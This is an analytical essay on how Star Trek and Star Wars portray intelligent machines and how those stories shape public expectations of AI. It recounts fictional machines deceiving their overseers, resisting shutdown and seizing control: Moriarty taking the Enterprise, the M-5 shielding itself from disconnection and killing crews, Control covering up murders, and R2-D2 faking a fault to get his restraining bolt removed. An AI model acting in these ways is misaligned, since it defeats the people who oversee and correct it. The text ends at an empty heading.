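# How Star Trek and Star Wars depict life with intelligent machines, and what the stories do to public expectations of AI

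## Two famous futures with intelligent machines

In April 2026, Elon Musk testified to a California court in his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI that he wanted "a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like 'Star Trek'" and not a Terminator one (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Roddenberry created Star Trek, a television series about space explorers whose machines mostly serve them well. *The Terminator* (1984) is a film about a machine that hunts people. People now use the two titles as names for the real future they hope for and the one they dread.

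Star Trek and Star Wars are the best-known stories in which people live every day among intelligent machines that mostly do not take over. The machines fly the ships, translate, repair things and give medical advice. Unlike most famous stories about thinking machines, neither franchise is mainly about artificial intelligence.

### The franchises and their audiences

Star Trek began on the American network NBC on 8 September 1966. Its creator, Gene Roddenberry, marketed it as a western in outer space, but he told friends that he was modelling it on *Gulliver's Travels*, so that each episode would work as both an adventure and a morality tale. The first series follows the crew of the starship *Enterprise* in the 23rd century. Their ship belongs to the United Federation of Planets, an idealised United Nations of humans and other species, and they explore, keep the peace and face moral dilemmas.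 Later series move to other crews and centuries. There are now twelve series, with 814 episodes in total, and thirteen feature films.

The ship's computer is the machine that appears most often. The crew speak to it, and it answers in a calm voice. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) added Data, an android (a robot built to resemble a human) who serves as an officer. The ship's doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* (from 1995) is a computer program projected as a man. Dangerous machines also appear, most famously the Borg, a collective of half-mechanical beings who absorb the species they meet.

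NBC cancelled the original series after 79 episodes, but reruns then made it famous. By 1974 it was on the air in more than 140 American markets and 54 abroad. The market-research firm Researchscape surveyed 1,051 American adults in November 2025, and 37% called themselves Star Trek fans. Among baby boomers, 80% had seen the original series, compared with 67% of Generation X, 38% of millennials and 25% of Generation Z, but in every generation more people had seen it than any later show.

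Star Wars began as a film written and directed by George Lucas, released in American cinemas on 25 May 1977. It takes place long ago in a distant galaxy, where rebels fight a tyrannical empire and a few gifted people draw on a mystical power called the Force. The spaceships make it look like science fiction, but much of it is closer to a fairy tale about knights. The characters call all robots droids, and droids are as common there as cars and farm tools are here. Two droids, R2-D2 and C-3PO, accompany the heroes from the first film on. R2-D2 is a squat repair droid on wheels that communicates in beeps, and C-3PO is a gold-plated, human-shaped translator with fussy manners. Later films add armies of battle droids.

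The live-action Star Wars films released in cinemas have earned more than 10 billion dollars. When Gallup polled Americans in 1999, before the release of the fourth film, one adult in four had never seen the original. YouGov's *Men are more likely than women to say that they like Star Wars* reports that 69% of Americans had watched at least one Star Wars film by December 2015, while 39% of women and 23% of men had never watched one. CFJC Today's *'Star Wars' Franchise Earned 33 Billion Viewing Minutes In 2025* (2026) reports that American viewers spent 33 billion minutes on Star Wars that year, according to the ratings company Nielsen, or a little over an hour and a half for each person in the country. The most-watched title was the 1977 film.

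These figures show that most American adults have encountered Star Trek or Star Wars, and that younger adults are much less likely than older ones to have seen the Star Trek of the 1960s. We can't use them to rank the two franchises, because calling oneself a fan, having once seen a film and leaving a series on for an evening are different things, and all the recent figures are American.

### Five terms

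*Artificial intelligence* (AI) has many competing definitions. A workable one appears in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a November 2018 report by the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The report takes "artificial" to mean made by human skill. It borrows its definition of "intelligence" from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who described it as "the sorts of things that minds can do", in particular the use of psychological skills to reach goals. This definition is broad enough to include both a spam filter, which does one small thing of this kind when it sorts emails, and Star Trek's Data, who does nearly all of them.

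An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools and taking many steps on its own, instead of only answering. If someone asks about a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot writes some advice, while an agent looks up flights, fills in the booking form, finds that the hotel is full and picks another. This matters for safety because an agent's mistakes are actions, and some actions are hard to undo.

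*AI takeover* means an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. The idea is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where manufactured workers rebel and destroy their masters. A takeover could also happen without violence, if governments and companies handed one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could overrule them or switch them off, and people then wanted the decisions back but could not get them.

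*Coexistence* is an outcome in which people and intelligent machines share a society and people keep a real say in it. In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis contrast *The Terminator* with imagined worlds of relative harmony. Their examples include the series *Star Trek: Discovery*, whose crew come to accept their ship's computer, Zora, as a person, and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines and humanoids have lived side by side for more than 9,000 years. The Culture is harmonious but may not meet this definition of coexistence. Its machines are kind, but they also do the governing, and it is open to argument whether its human citizens keep a real say or merely live comfortably.

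*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers and users intend, and *misalignment* is the lack of it. An email assistant told to clear a crowded inbox is slightly misaligned if it deletes every unread message, because the user did not mean that. Alignment does not depend on whether the intention is good, so a battle droid that fires on villagers because its owner ordered it to is well aligned with its owner. People and machines can coexist despite some misalignment, as long as people notice the fault and can correct the machine.

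### Where they stand among stories about AI

The Royal Society's report is the usual starting point for studying such stories. It summarises the presentations and discussions at four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018, which had more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, literary scholars, historians, journalists and policymakers. It covers the English-speaking West, mainly Britain, and is not presented as a systematic review. Its judgement that much of what the stories depict is "decades if not centuries" away dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

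Its first main finding is that popular portrayals of AI tend to be either wildly optimistic or melodramatically gloomy. Each hope has a matching fear. People hope that AI will cure disease and lengthen life, but fear that they will lose their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work and fear becoming obsolete. Machines that satisfy every wish for company may leave people estranged from one another, and machines that defend a country may enslave or destroy its inhabitants. Whether the outcome is hoped for or feared depends largely on who is in control. One workshop speaker had analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Members of the public raised the same concern in separate Royal Society discussions about machine learning.

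Star Trek and Star Wars fit this pattern badly. Star Trek depicts a near-utopia, but Roddenberry's idea was that humanity had learned from its past and ended violence. The helpful computer accompanied that change but did not cause it. Star Wars depicts tyranny, slavery and war on an enormous scale, but an emperor and his servants are to blame. Living people give most of the orders in both, and AI does not explain why one world seems close to heaven and the other fairly close to hell.

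Intelligent machines appear as friends or tools, like R2-D2, more often in Japanese fiction than in British or American fiction. The British media most often use the Terminator to represent such machines, whereas in Japan, the Royal Society notes, the usual figure is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

Extremes do not dominate everything people read about AI, either. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites an analysis of *New York Times* articles which found that coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. The finding about extremes is therefore safer to apply to fiction than to newspapers. It also seems to describe much of the talk inside the technology industry. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a paper that applies anthropology to AI, counts the claim that AI "will either save or kill us all" among Silicon Valley's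 origin stories, and suggests that mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English "probably" did most to shape them. However, it is difficult to trace a whole industry's outlook to what its members read.

The second main finding is that fiction tends to give intelligent machines a human shape. The Royal Society offers several explanations. People consider themselves the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in their own image. The machines in stories also tend to do human jobs. C-3PO, for example, works as a translator and diplomat and looks like a metal person. Finally, film needs something to show, and audiences can immediately tell when an actor in a costume is frightened, loyal or offended.

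A smaller tradition depicts machines without bodies of this kind. It includes E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", the computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) and the computer of the *Enterprise*. Star Trek has both types aboard the same ship, while nearly all the intelligent machines in Star Wars move on legs, wheels or treads. This choice may affect public debate. The workshop participants worried that attention to humanoid robots crowds out questions about software already in use, such as whether it treats people fairly and how it affects their privacy. They also worried that the debate about jobs is misdirected when everyone pictures a robot sitting at a human worker's desk.

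### Three questions about one golden robot

That worry mixes three questions that need separate treatment: what a story shows, how it affects its viewers' beliefs, and whether anything in it is evidence about the real future. C-3PO's body can serve as an example for all three.

Anyone can settle a dispute about what the films show by replaying the scene. C-3PO, for example, has two arms, two legs and a face, is very anxious, and translates between species.

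To learn whether C-3PO has led viewers to expect a translating machine to have a face or feelings, researchers need surveys or experiments that compare people who have seen him with similar people who have not. There are reasons to suspect some influence. The Royal Society argues that most people know little about how AI works, so their expectations come from the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites one survey in which 58% of respondents said they get information about AI from films, television and social media, and a 2016 survey in which only 19% had seen none of a list of AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. But the first figure combines fiction with social media content of every kind, and the second measures whether people had seen the films, not whether the films shaped their expectations.

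C-3PO's existence on screen should not make anyone think that real translating machines are more likely to have bodies. Lucas needed a character whom an actor could play and an audience could like, so he would have given C-3PO a body whatever the truth about machine translation. Translation programs turned out not to have bodies, but if they had, the film would have been right by luck.

A story can shape public expectations, forecast accurately or argue soundly without doing the other two. C-3PO may have shaped the expectations of millions of people and still be worthless as a forecast, and a careful novel that nobody read might contain a sound argument about machines. An argument in a story can be checked like any other, by asking whether its premises hold outside the story.

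## Star Trek: a powerful computer, a few artificial persons, and humans in command

Star Trek's writers used several devices, rather than a single rule, to keep machines subordinate to humans. They gave the ship's computer great ability but almost no initiative. They kept artificial persons rare, made most of them want to be like people, and left human officers in command. When a machine goes wrong, the crew usually fixes the problem before the episode ends. Each of these devices works most of the time but fails in at least one episode.

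### A computer that waits for orders

In *The Next Generation*, the computer of the *Enterprise* answers questions, finds missing crew members, keeps the air breathable and simulates whole cities. It rarely acts without being asked, and it doesn't propose a different mission or request more memory. Patheos' *Google and ChatGPT vs. the Star Trek Computers* describes its answers as terse but generally reliable, and says it at least admits when it lacks the information. To take over, a machine would have to pursue an aim over a long time against people's wishes, and a computer that finishes one request and then waits for the next has no such aim, however much it knows.

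The main exception is "Emergence" (1994), in which the ship's systems link up to form a mind and use the ship to create a new form of life. The new being then leaves, and the computer goes back to responding to commands.

"Elementary, Dear Data" (1988) shows how an obedient computer can be dangerous when it is given a careless order. The episode guide on Fandom, a network of fan-written encyclopedias, summarises the plot. Data, the android officer, and Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer, are playing Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson on the holodeck, a room where the computer creates scenes and characters that people can touch. Data has memorised every Holmes story, so he names the culprit within moments and spoils the game. The ship's doctor, Katherine Pulaski, tells him that he could never solve a mystery he hadn't read. Data asks the computer for a new one, but it only recombines the old plots,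 and he recognises the pieces. La Forge then asks the computer for an opponent capable of defeating Data.

He meant to say Holmes, but the computer carries out the request as he spoke it and creates an opponent who can defeat Data, which takes a mind to match Data's. That opponent, Professor Moriarty, the villain of the Holmes stories, becomes aware that he is inside a simulation and gains access to the ship's computer. An officer on the bridge notices a surge of power, but it passes and nobody looks into it.

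Moriarty kidnaps Pulaski and shakes the ship to prove he can. The crew can't end the program because La Forge's request has overridden the normal controls, and they won't risk destroying the simulation with Pulaski inside. Captain Picard goes in to talk. Moriarty says he has outgrown his programming and wants to go on existing. Picard replies that nobody knows how to give him a life outside the holodeck, but promises to store him while the Federation looks for a way. Moriarty accepts, releases Pulaski and gives back control of the ship.

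This is misalignment without ill will. La Forge got one name wrong, and the computer followed his words rather than his intention. The computer's lack of initiative made things worse, since a human assistant would probably have asked whether he really meant Data. In *Is Our AI on the Way to Becoming Control?* (Skibba, 2019), an article on the official Star Trek website, Georgia Tech computer scientist Mark Riedl gives a similar example. A sick person tells a care robot to fetch some medicine as soon as possible, and the robot knocks people down on the way and breaks into the pharmacy.

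Picard's solution depends on Moriarty believing him. The production crew had filmed a different ending, in which Picard knew that Moriarty could already leave the holodeck and lied to him about it. Gene Roddenberry cut it because he thought it made Picard look deceitful. In the sequel, "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), Moriarty returns, angry that Picard's promise has come to nothing, and reveals that he was aware of time passing while in storage, as Tor.com's rewatch of *Star Trek* (2012) recounts. He traps Picard in a simulated *Enterprise*, learns the command codes from him and seizes the real ship. Picard wins it back with the kind of lie that Roddenberry had refused to show four years earlier. He lures Moriarty into another simulation, where Moriarty believes he is free and sets off to explore a galaxy that exists only in a box on a table.

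### The hearing over Data

Data was the first and only android of his type to enter Starfleet, the Federation's service for exploration and defence, according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha. Nobody else in Starfleet knows how to build one. Data has an off switch, and one android in a crew of about a thousand is in a poor position to take over anything, though thousands of androids would be in a stronger one.

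"The Measure of a Man", first broadcast on 13 February 1989, is about a plan to make artificial persons. Its writer, Melinda Snodgrass, had been an attorney, and most of the drama takes place at a legal hearing.

Commander Bruce Maddox, a robotics researcher, comes aboard and asks to take Data apart to learn how his brain works, so that he can build more androids. He promises to put Data together again afterwards. Maddox had been the only member of the committee considering Data's application to Starfleet to vote against it, on the grounds that Data was not sentient. Data reviews the plan and concludes that Maddox doesn't understand the brain well enough to do this safely. He also expects that the procedure would preserve the facts in his memory but might lose the quality of the experiences.

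Data refuses, and Starfleet orders him to report to Maddox anyway. When Picard mentions how valuable the research could be, Data brings up La Forge, a blind officer whose visor gives him better sight than human eyes. Data asks why Starfleet doesn't require every officer to replace their eyes with visors (DeCandido, 2011, *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*). Starfleet is demanding a sacrifice from Data that it would never demand from a human.

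Data resigns. Maddox objects that Data can't resign, because he is Starfleet's property, and Phillipa Louvois, the legal officer at the nearby starbase, agrees. She relies on the Acts of Cumberland, which TrekCore's *Episode Trivia* dates to the early 21st century. Picard challenges her decision and gets a hearing. Louvois's office is new and has no staff, so Picard has to defend Data, and William Riker, Picard's second in command and Data's friend, has to argue for Maddox. Louvois warns Riker that if he holds back, she will immediately rule against Data.

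Riker does his job well. He has Data bend a steel bar, then removes Data's forearm to show the court what is inside. He argues that a man built this hardware and wrote this software to serve human needs. Finally, he walks up behind Data and switches him off. Data slumps in his chair, and Riker announces that "Pinocchio is broken", as quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*. The off switch makes Data safer to live with, but Riker's use of it in court almost loses Data his freedom.

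During a break, Picard talks to Guinan, who runs the ship's bar. She says that many worlds have had disposable creatures to do their dirty work. Picard realises she is talking about slavery and changes his argument.

Picard begins by conceding that Data is a machine and that a man made him. Neither fact settles who owns Data, since parents also make their children. Picard then asks Data about the things he packed when he thought he was leaving the ship. They include his medals, a book from Picard and a small holographic portrait of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate with whom he had once been intimate. Data has no practical use for any of them, so his packing them suggests that he has attachments.

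Next Picard calls Maddox and asks him to define sentience. Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard gets him to accept that Data is intelligent, and Data shows self-awareness by describing the hearing and what he stands to lose in it. Nobody can say how to measure consciousness. Picard claims only the first two and asks what Data would be if he had even a trace of the third. The website The Companion wrongly reports that he proves all three.

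Maddox has said he wants hundreds of androids, or thousands if Starfleet needs them. Picard replies that one Data is a curiosity but thousands would be a race, and that later generations will judge the Federation by how it treated them. His argument requires only that Data might be conscious, that nobody can check, and that a mistake repeated thousands of times would create a population of slaves.

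This is a good argument against owning Data, but it is hard to know which other machines it covers. The ship's computer is intelligent by most ordinary tests, and nobody can measure its consciousness either, yet the crew give it orders without a hearing on its status. Picard wins partly because Data has a face, friends and a box of keepsakes. DeCandido also notices that Riker never gets to question Maddox or make a closing statement. The court therefore never hears the best case for the research, which might have included the human lives that androids could save by doing dangerous work.

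Louvois rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property. She says she doesn't know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one herself, but that he must be free to explore the question. Data formally refuses the procedure, then encourages Maddox to continue his research. Maddox, who has called Data "it" almost throughout, now calls him "he".

The ruling gives Data the right to choose, but Louvois doesn't rule that he is conscious or say what Starfleet would owe the next android. That question returns in "The Offspring" (1990), when Data builds a daughter, Lal, and an admiral orders him to hand her over to Starfleet. In a scene quoted in Tor.com's rewatch of "The Offspring" (2012), Picard refuses to help and tells the admiral that Starfleet accepts the androids' sentience but ignores their liberty. No court has to decide, because Lal's brain fails and she dies, leaving Data once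 again the only android in the crew.

### Copies of the Doctor

Software is much harder to keep rare. The Doctor in *Voyager* is a hologram, and Starfleet has installed the same program, the Mark I, on other ships. In "Author, Author", broadcast on 18 April 2001, he writes an interactive novel about a holographic doctor whose crewmates mistreat him. He wants to draw attention to the other Mark I holograms, whom Starfleet has moved to menial work.

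The Doctor's publisher releases his novel without his permission and refuses to recall it. His ship is far from home, so an arbiter hears the case over a long-distance link. The publisher argues that the Doctor is not legally a person and therefore has no rights as an author. The arbiter declines to decide whether he is a person, saying that others will have to settle that one day. But he rules that the Doctor is an artist who may control his own work, and orders the publisher to recall every copy.

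Both tribunals avoid the question of what a machine is and grant the least that will resolve the dispute. The arbiter gives the Doctor control over one book. Louvois's earlier ruling went further by ending Starfleet's claim to own Data, but it evidently did little for holograms in general.

The last scene takes place months later on an asteroid, where several Mark I holograms with the Doctor's face are doing menial labour. One of them recommends the novel to another. These are the disposable workers that Guinan warned about, and Starfleet made them without taking Data apart. The holograms are numerous and have a grievance, and they are now sharing a novel about it, though nothing in the scene suggests an uprising.

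### Machines that want to be like people

Data tries for years to become more human by playing poker, keeping mementoes and studying jokes. Because he wants people to accept him, he has good reason to keep them alive and care what they think, and a takeover would destroy his chance of acceptance. The Doctor also cares about the people around him. When his crewmates are hurt to recognise themselves in the cruel characters of his novel, he revises it to spare them.

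But nobody on board can see these motives directly. Data has an older brother, Lore, who looks just like him and was also built by Noonien Soong. In "Datalore" (1988), Lore tries to betray the *Enterprise* to the Crystalline Entity, a vast creature that destroys life on whole planets. Wesley Crusher, a teenager on the ship, ends the threat by beaming Lore into space, but nobody has repaired Lore, and he returns in later episodes. Soong eventually tells Data that the only real difference between the brothers was some programming. The crew trust Data because of how he has behaved over the years. That is reasonable, but it would not have helped them with an android who behaved well until he had a chance to do harm.

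A loyal artificial person can still be dangerous if somebody else can reach its programming. In "Brothers" (1990), a hidden signal from Soong, Data's maker, takes over Data's behaviour. Data imitates Picard's voice, locks the crew out of the controls and flies the ship to Soong, and afterwards he remembers none of it. Skibba points out that hacking also affects the Doctor and Airiam, a part-human, part-machine officer in *Discovery*.

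Wanting to be a person does not make a machine safe, either. Moriarty wants a life of his own and takes a hostage to get it. Control, a computer system in the second season of *Discovery* (2019), is trying to become sentient, and *Redshirts, Red Angels, and Red Herrings* (2019), a review of one episode, says that it "wants to be a real boy". By that point it has killed four admirals and created false images of them to hide their deaths. Data and the Doctor are safer because they are attached to particular people and would hate to lose them.

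### What goes wrong, and what fixes it

A machine can also acquire the wrong human qualities. In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), the famous designer Richard Daystrom installs the M-5, a machine meant to run the *Enterprise* without a crew. At first it does everything faster than people could. It also cuts power and life support to empty parts of the ship and draws extra energy for no clear reason, but Daystrom insists that it is working properly. After it wins a mock battle against two other ships, the commodore in charge jokingly calls Captain Kirk "Captain Dunsel", using a Starfleet academy word for a part that serves no purpose.

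Then the M-5 leaves its course and destroys an unmanned freighter. Kirk orders his officers to disconnect it, but it has surrounded itself with a force field. A crewman tries to cut its power and dies when the M-5 connects itself directly to the engines. Four ships arrive for a second exercise, and the M-5 attacks them with its weapons at full strength. It kills 53 people on one ship and everyone on another.

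Daystrom admits that he copied patterns from his own mind into the M-5, which seems to have given the machine his judgement as well as his intelligence. He achieved great things when he was young and is desperate to do so again. When he tries to reason with the M-5, he ends up lamenting his career and boasting that neither of them can be beaten.

Kirk changes his approach and asks the M-5 what its purpose is. It answers that it exists to protect lives, and he tells it that it has committed murder. The M-5 accepts this, concludes that it must die and shuts itself down. The *Enterprise* is now crippled and silent, and the remaining ships have permission to destroy it. Kirk lets it drift with its shields down, hoping that the commodore will hold his fire, and at the last moment the commodore does.

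Kirk defeats so many computers in the original series that Tor.com's *Star Trek: Discovery Explains Why Kirk and Picard Never Trust Holograms* (2019) calls it almost a part-time job. The argument he uses on the M-5 can work only on a machine that believes murder is wrong and applies that belief to itself when someone points out that it has committed murder. The crew had already tried and failed to switch the M-5 off, cut its power and take back the controls by hand.

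The Federation seems to have forgiven Daystrom. "The Measure of a Man" contains the first mention of the Daystrom Institute, a research centre. *Taking Measure of "The Measure of a Man"* (2019), on the official Star Trek website, describes the name as a tribute to the character.

The Borg absorb other species deliberately, so nobody can stop them by showing them that they have betrayed their purpose. They speak as "we" because they share one mind. The Federation did not build them, so it cannot correct their design and can only defend itself. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Borg capture Picard and join him to the collective. His crew get him back and use his link to send the Borg ship a command to sleep, and the ship then destroys itself. That saves Earth, but the Borg survive elsewhere. Because the Borg are only half mechanical, their victory would count only loosely as an AI takeover.

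Control is closer to the usual idea. Section 31, a secret intelligence organisation, built it to analyse threats. In TrekToday's *Control In Control*, the producer Alex Kurtzman explains that this task led to mass murder because Control concluded that humans and other species would never fully come together, considered this inefficient and decided to eliminate all organic life. Skibba describes Control as fulfilling its mission in a way its designers never intended. La Forge's mistake was to name the wrong opponent in a single request, whereas Control had a permanent mission and access to ships and weapons. That mission did not state that the people it protected should stay alive, a requirement too obvious to mention.

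The crew of the *Discovery* defeat it without a speech. They destroy the human body it is using and take the data that would have made it fully sentient more than nine hundred years into the future, out of its reach. Burt notes in *Star Trek: Discovery Is No Longer Here For Your A.I. Anxiety* that the idea of AI as something to fear remained after this defeat, and that the third season turned towards a more hopeful view. The writers, who had relied on a computer without initiative, then gave the ship's own computer feelings. It becomes Zora, whom the crew accept as a person.

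In *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), a government tries to prevent such failures by law. After synthetic workers at a shipyard on Mars attack it and kill tens of thousands of people, the Federation bans synthetic life for over a decade. During the ban, Maddox, the man who wanted to dismantle Data, continues his work in secret and makes the androids Dahj and Soji. The attack turns out to have been sabotage by Romulans, members of a rival power, who feared artificial life and wanted everyone else to fear it too. The Federation then lifts the ban.

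The ban wrongly assumed that the workers had rebelled. It did reduce a serious danger by keeping synthetic workers out of the shipyards, since an enemy could turn the whole workforce into a weapon whatever the machines themselves wanted. But it failed to stop one determined researcher, and it punished the machines for what the Romulans had done. The story also shows that the Federation had built a large artificial workforce despite the arguments at Data's hearing about creating a race of slaves.

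### Why the crew still have jobs

Riedl discussed Star Trek again in *Fascinating* (2026), an interview with his university, Georgia Tech. He had just joined actors from the series on a panel at a 60th-anniversary convention in Philadelphia. Each panellist had to name the episode that best exemplifies AI, and he chose "The Ultimate Computer" because so much of its dialogue is about people who face becoming obsolete. He compared them to today's software engineers and mathematicians.

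He then contrasted this with *The Next Generation*, where the computer is so powerful that it can do most of the crew's work when they are incapacitated. In his view, these people have technology that could replace all of them but have "chosen human expertise and human decision-making instead". He concluded that society has a choice.

The episodes support him on the machines' ability. The M-5 wins its first battle without help, and Data can fly the ship alone in "Brothers". There is less evidence of a choice to keep humans in command. Starfleet has already put the M-5 in charge of a starship, and Kirk keeps his job because it kills people. "The Ultimate Computer" doesn't show what Starfleet would have done with a machine that worked. By Picard's time the matter seems settled, but nobody on the bridge explains who settled it or why, so viewers have to infer that somebody decided to keep people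 in command.

Such a choice is easy to maintain when it has no disadvantages. Suppose the Romulans built a fleet of ships like the M-5, without its faults, that reacted faster than any human crew. Starfleet would then have to accept defeats, find some advantage that human crews still had, persuade the Romulans to give up their machines, or automate its own ships. *The Next Generation* never puts Starfleet in this position. When Starfleet prepares for the Borg in "Peak Performance" (1989), it sends the *Enterprise* crew to practise in a war game. That is a reasonable response because the writers made sure that human officers could still win.

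The Federation also lacks commercial competition. In Picard's day it largely does without money, so no shipping company can undercut another by dismissing its crews, and an officer who lost her job would not lose her home. Riedl's comparison with software engineers is weakest here, because engineers work for competing firms and need their wages to live.

Elsewhere in the series, people face pressures that look more like competition, and they often give in. Section 31 is afraid of missing a threat, so it hands its analysis to Control. Starfleet wants more androids, so it backs Maddox against Data and then tries to take Lal. It also needs labour, so it sends holograms to work on an asteroid. The Federation needs ships quickly to evacuate the Romulans from a dying star, so it has synthetic workers build them on Mars. Individuals with strong principles sometimes prevent the worst outcomes, as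 Picard does twice, but Starfleet can't count on him being present for every such decision.

The stories contain one good reason for the choice to last, although Riedl doesn't mention it. Picard's crew explore because they want to see the galaxy for themselves. A computer could visit a new planet and send back a report, but then nobody would have gone there. For people who value the work itself, automating it would defeat the purpose, even if the machine did it better. This could keep humans on the bridge for a very long time. The same reason doesn't apply to threat analysis, mining or shipbuilding, where people mostly want the result, and the Federation gave those jobs to machines.

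## Star Wars: droids as servants and property

People in Star Wars use machines for much more than mining and shipbuilding. *The Life of Droids* (Gibbons, Denton and Yu, 2025), an article in an education journal, quotes a 2006 guide by Daniel Wallace in which millions of droids negotiate treaties, cure plagues, nurse children, cook meals and burn rubbish every day. Nobody in the Star Wars films holds a hearing like the one Starfleet needed to find out whether it owned Data, because everybody assumes that a droid belongs to somebody.

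Owners control droids through the right to buy and sell them, restraining bolts, memory wipes, prohibitions that makers build in, and designs that suit each droid to one kind of work. Droid armies also use central control. Someone gets around each of these controls at some point, but seldom to free a droid.

### For sale

In the first film (1977), Jawas, scavengers on the desert planet Tatooine, capture R2-D2 and C-3PO and sell them to a farmer, Owen Lars. In the published screenplay, *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*, Owen first says he has no need for a droid like C-3PO. C-3PO replies that he has over thirty other functions, and that his first job involved machines very similar to the ones on Owen's farm. Owen asks whether he speaks a particular language, tells him to shut up and buys him. When the second droid Owen has chosen immediately breaks down, C-3PO recommends his friend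 R2-D2 as a bargain. According to the University of Illinois Library's *Script Context*, Owen and the Jawas settled on R2-D2 without C-3PO's advice in an earlier draft.

Social custom reinforces the droids' status as property. Obi-Wan Kenobi, an old knight traveling with Owen's nephew, Luke Skywalker, tells a soldier that the droids are for sale if he wants them. Obi-Wan is bluffing, but the soldier finds nothing odd in the offer. When Luke then takes the droids into a cantina full of smugglers and murderers, the bartender shouts that he doesn't serve their kind. Luke asks the droids to wait outside, and C-3PO heartily agrees.

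Being owned doesn't stop a droid from leaving when it has business elsewhere. R2-D2 is carrying a message for Kenobi from Princess Leia, a leader of the rebellion, along with the plans of an enemy battle station. He tells Luke that he is Kenobi's property, and that night he rolls off into the desert to find Kenobi. When Luke repeats the claim, Kenobi can't remember ever owning a droid. C-3PO says their last master was a Captain Antilles. R2-D2 seems to have falsely claimed to be Kenobi's so that he could get away from his real owner, which suggests that he understands property well but doesn't feel bound by it.

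### Bolts and callers

A restraining bolt is a small cylinder that an owner attaches to a droid to restrict it to actions the owner wants. According to the official Star Wars website's entry, *Restraining Bolt*, it works with a "caller", a handheld device that forces the droid to stop what it is doing and report to its master.

When Luke comes back to the garage and finds both droids missing, he uses a caller. It hums, and C-3PO yelps and pops up from behind a small spaceship, begging Luke not to deactivate him. The bolt makes C-3PO come out even though he still wants to hide.

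R2-D2 doesn't answer the call, because Luke has already taken off his bolt. While Luke was cleaning him, R2-D2 played a few seconds of Leia's message over and over. Then, with C-3PO translating, he claimed that the bolt had short-circuited his recorder and that he might be able to play the rest without it. Luke, captivated by the princess, decided that R2-D2 was too small to run away and removed the bolt. The message vanished immediately. R2-D2 had made up the fault to deceive the person who had the power to free him. George Lucas added this trick only in the draft of March 1976, shortly before filming.

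Later in the same screenplay, Luke repairs C-3PO's broken arm and is about to refit the droid's bolt when C-3PO looks at him nervously. Luke thinks for a moment and puts the bolt on the table, and C-3PO stays with him anyway.

In *Solo* (2018), droids lose their restraining bolts in large numbers. L3-37, the co-pilot of the gambler Lando Calrissian, demands equal rights for droids. While the crew are stealing fuel from the mines of the planet Kessel, she removes the bolt of DD-BD, a droid who manages the command centre. DD-BD is the first droid freed there, according to the entry *DD-BD* in the fan encyclopedia Archivum. More droids follow, then the living slaves, and the mine is soon in open revolt, which gives the thieves a useful distraction. Soon after L3-37 announces that she has found her purpose in life, the guards shoot her down.

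### Memory wipes

A memory wipe erases a droid's experiences but leaves its skills, so it can still work but no longer knows whom it worked for. According to background material for the franchise, most droids start without real awareness but may develop it as they gain experience, and frequent wipes also prevent this.

At the end of *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), a friendly senator, Bail Organa, tells Captain Antilles to have C-3PO's mind wiped. The Jedi knight Anakin Skywalker, who built C-3PO when he was a boy, has become Darth Vader, the tyrant's enforcer. C-3PO knows that Anakin had secretly married the senator Padmé Amidala and that she has died after giving birth to twins. Organa orders the wipe because he is adopting one of the children. C-3PO briefly shows dismay before the scene moves on.

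C-3PO's memory is still wiped about two decades later, when he arrives at the Lars farm in the 1977 film with no idea that he has lived there before or that his maker grew up nearby. Organa's order explains this, though Gibbons and colleagues treat it as an inconsistency between the films. The order doesn't explain why Owen fails to recognise a droid who used to work for his family.

Organa has a good reason to have C-3PO's memory wiped, since a talkative droid could get two infants killed. But he doesn't ask C-3PO whether he can keep a secret, and he leaves R2-D2's memory intact even though R2-D2 knows much the same things.

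R2-D2 escapes a wipe in the 1977 film too. At dinner Owen orders Luke to take the droid into town the next day and have its memory flushed, because he doesn't want the name Kenobi mentioned in his house, but R2-D2 leaves before morning. Owen doesn't know that the droid is carrying plans the rebels need. If R2-D2 had stayed, the rebels would probably have lost the plans, and the war with them.

### Forbidden words

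Some limits are built into a droid's programming, so they work without a restraining bolt or an owner nearby. In *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), the heroes find a dagger with an inscription in the language of the Sith, the ancient enemies of the Jedi. C-3PO can read it, but his programming prevents him from translating the language, under a rule he believes the senate of the Old Republic passed. The Old Republic fell more than fifty years before the events of the film, but the rule still binds C-3PO, against his friends' wishes and his own.

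C-3PO's friends take him to Babu Frik, a mechanic who can extract the translation by force, but the procedure will erase the droid's memory. C-3PO agrees after taking a last look at his friends. The procedure works, and he no longer recognizes them when he wakes up. R2-D2 later restores his memory from a backup, so both the prohibition and the wipe are undone by the end of the film.

An owner's order can be enough to make a droid break a weaker rule. In *Return of the Jedi* (1983), the Ewoks take C-3PO for a god and prepare to cook his companions. C-3PO objects that impersonating a deity is against his programming. Luke orders him to threaten the Ewoks with his magic, then uses the Force to lift him into the air. C-3PO obeys, though alarmed, and saves everyone's lives. Luke had a good reason to make him break the rule, but an owner with a bad reason could have given the same order.

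### Built for one job

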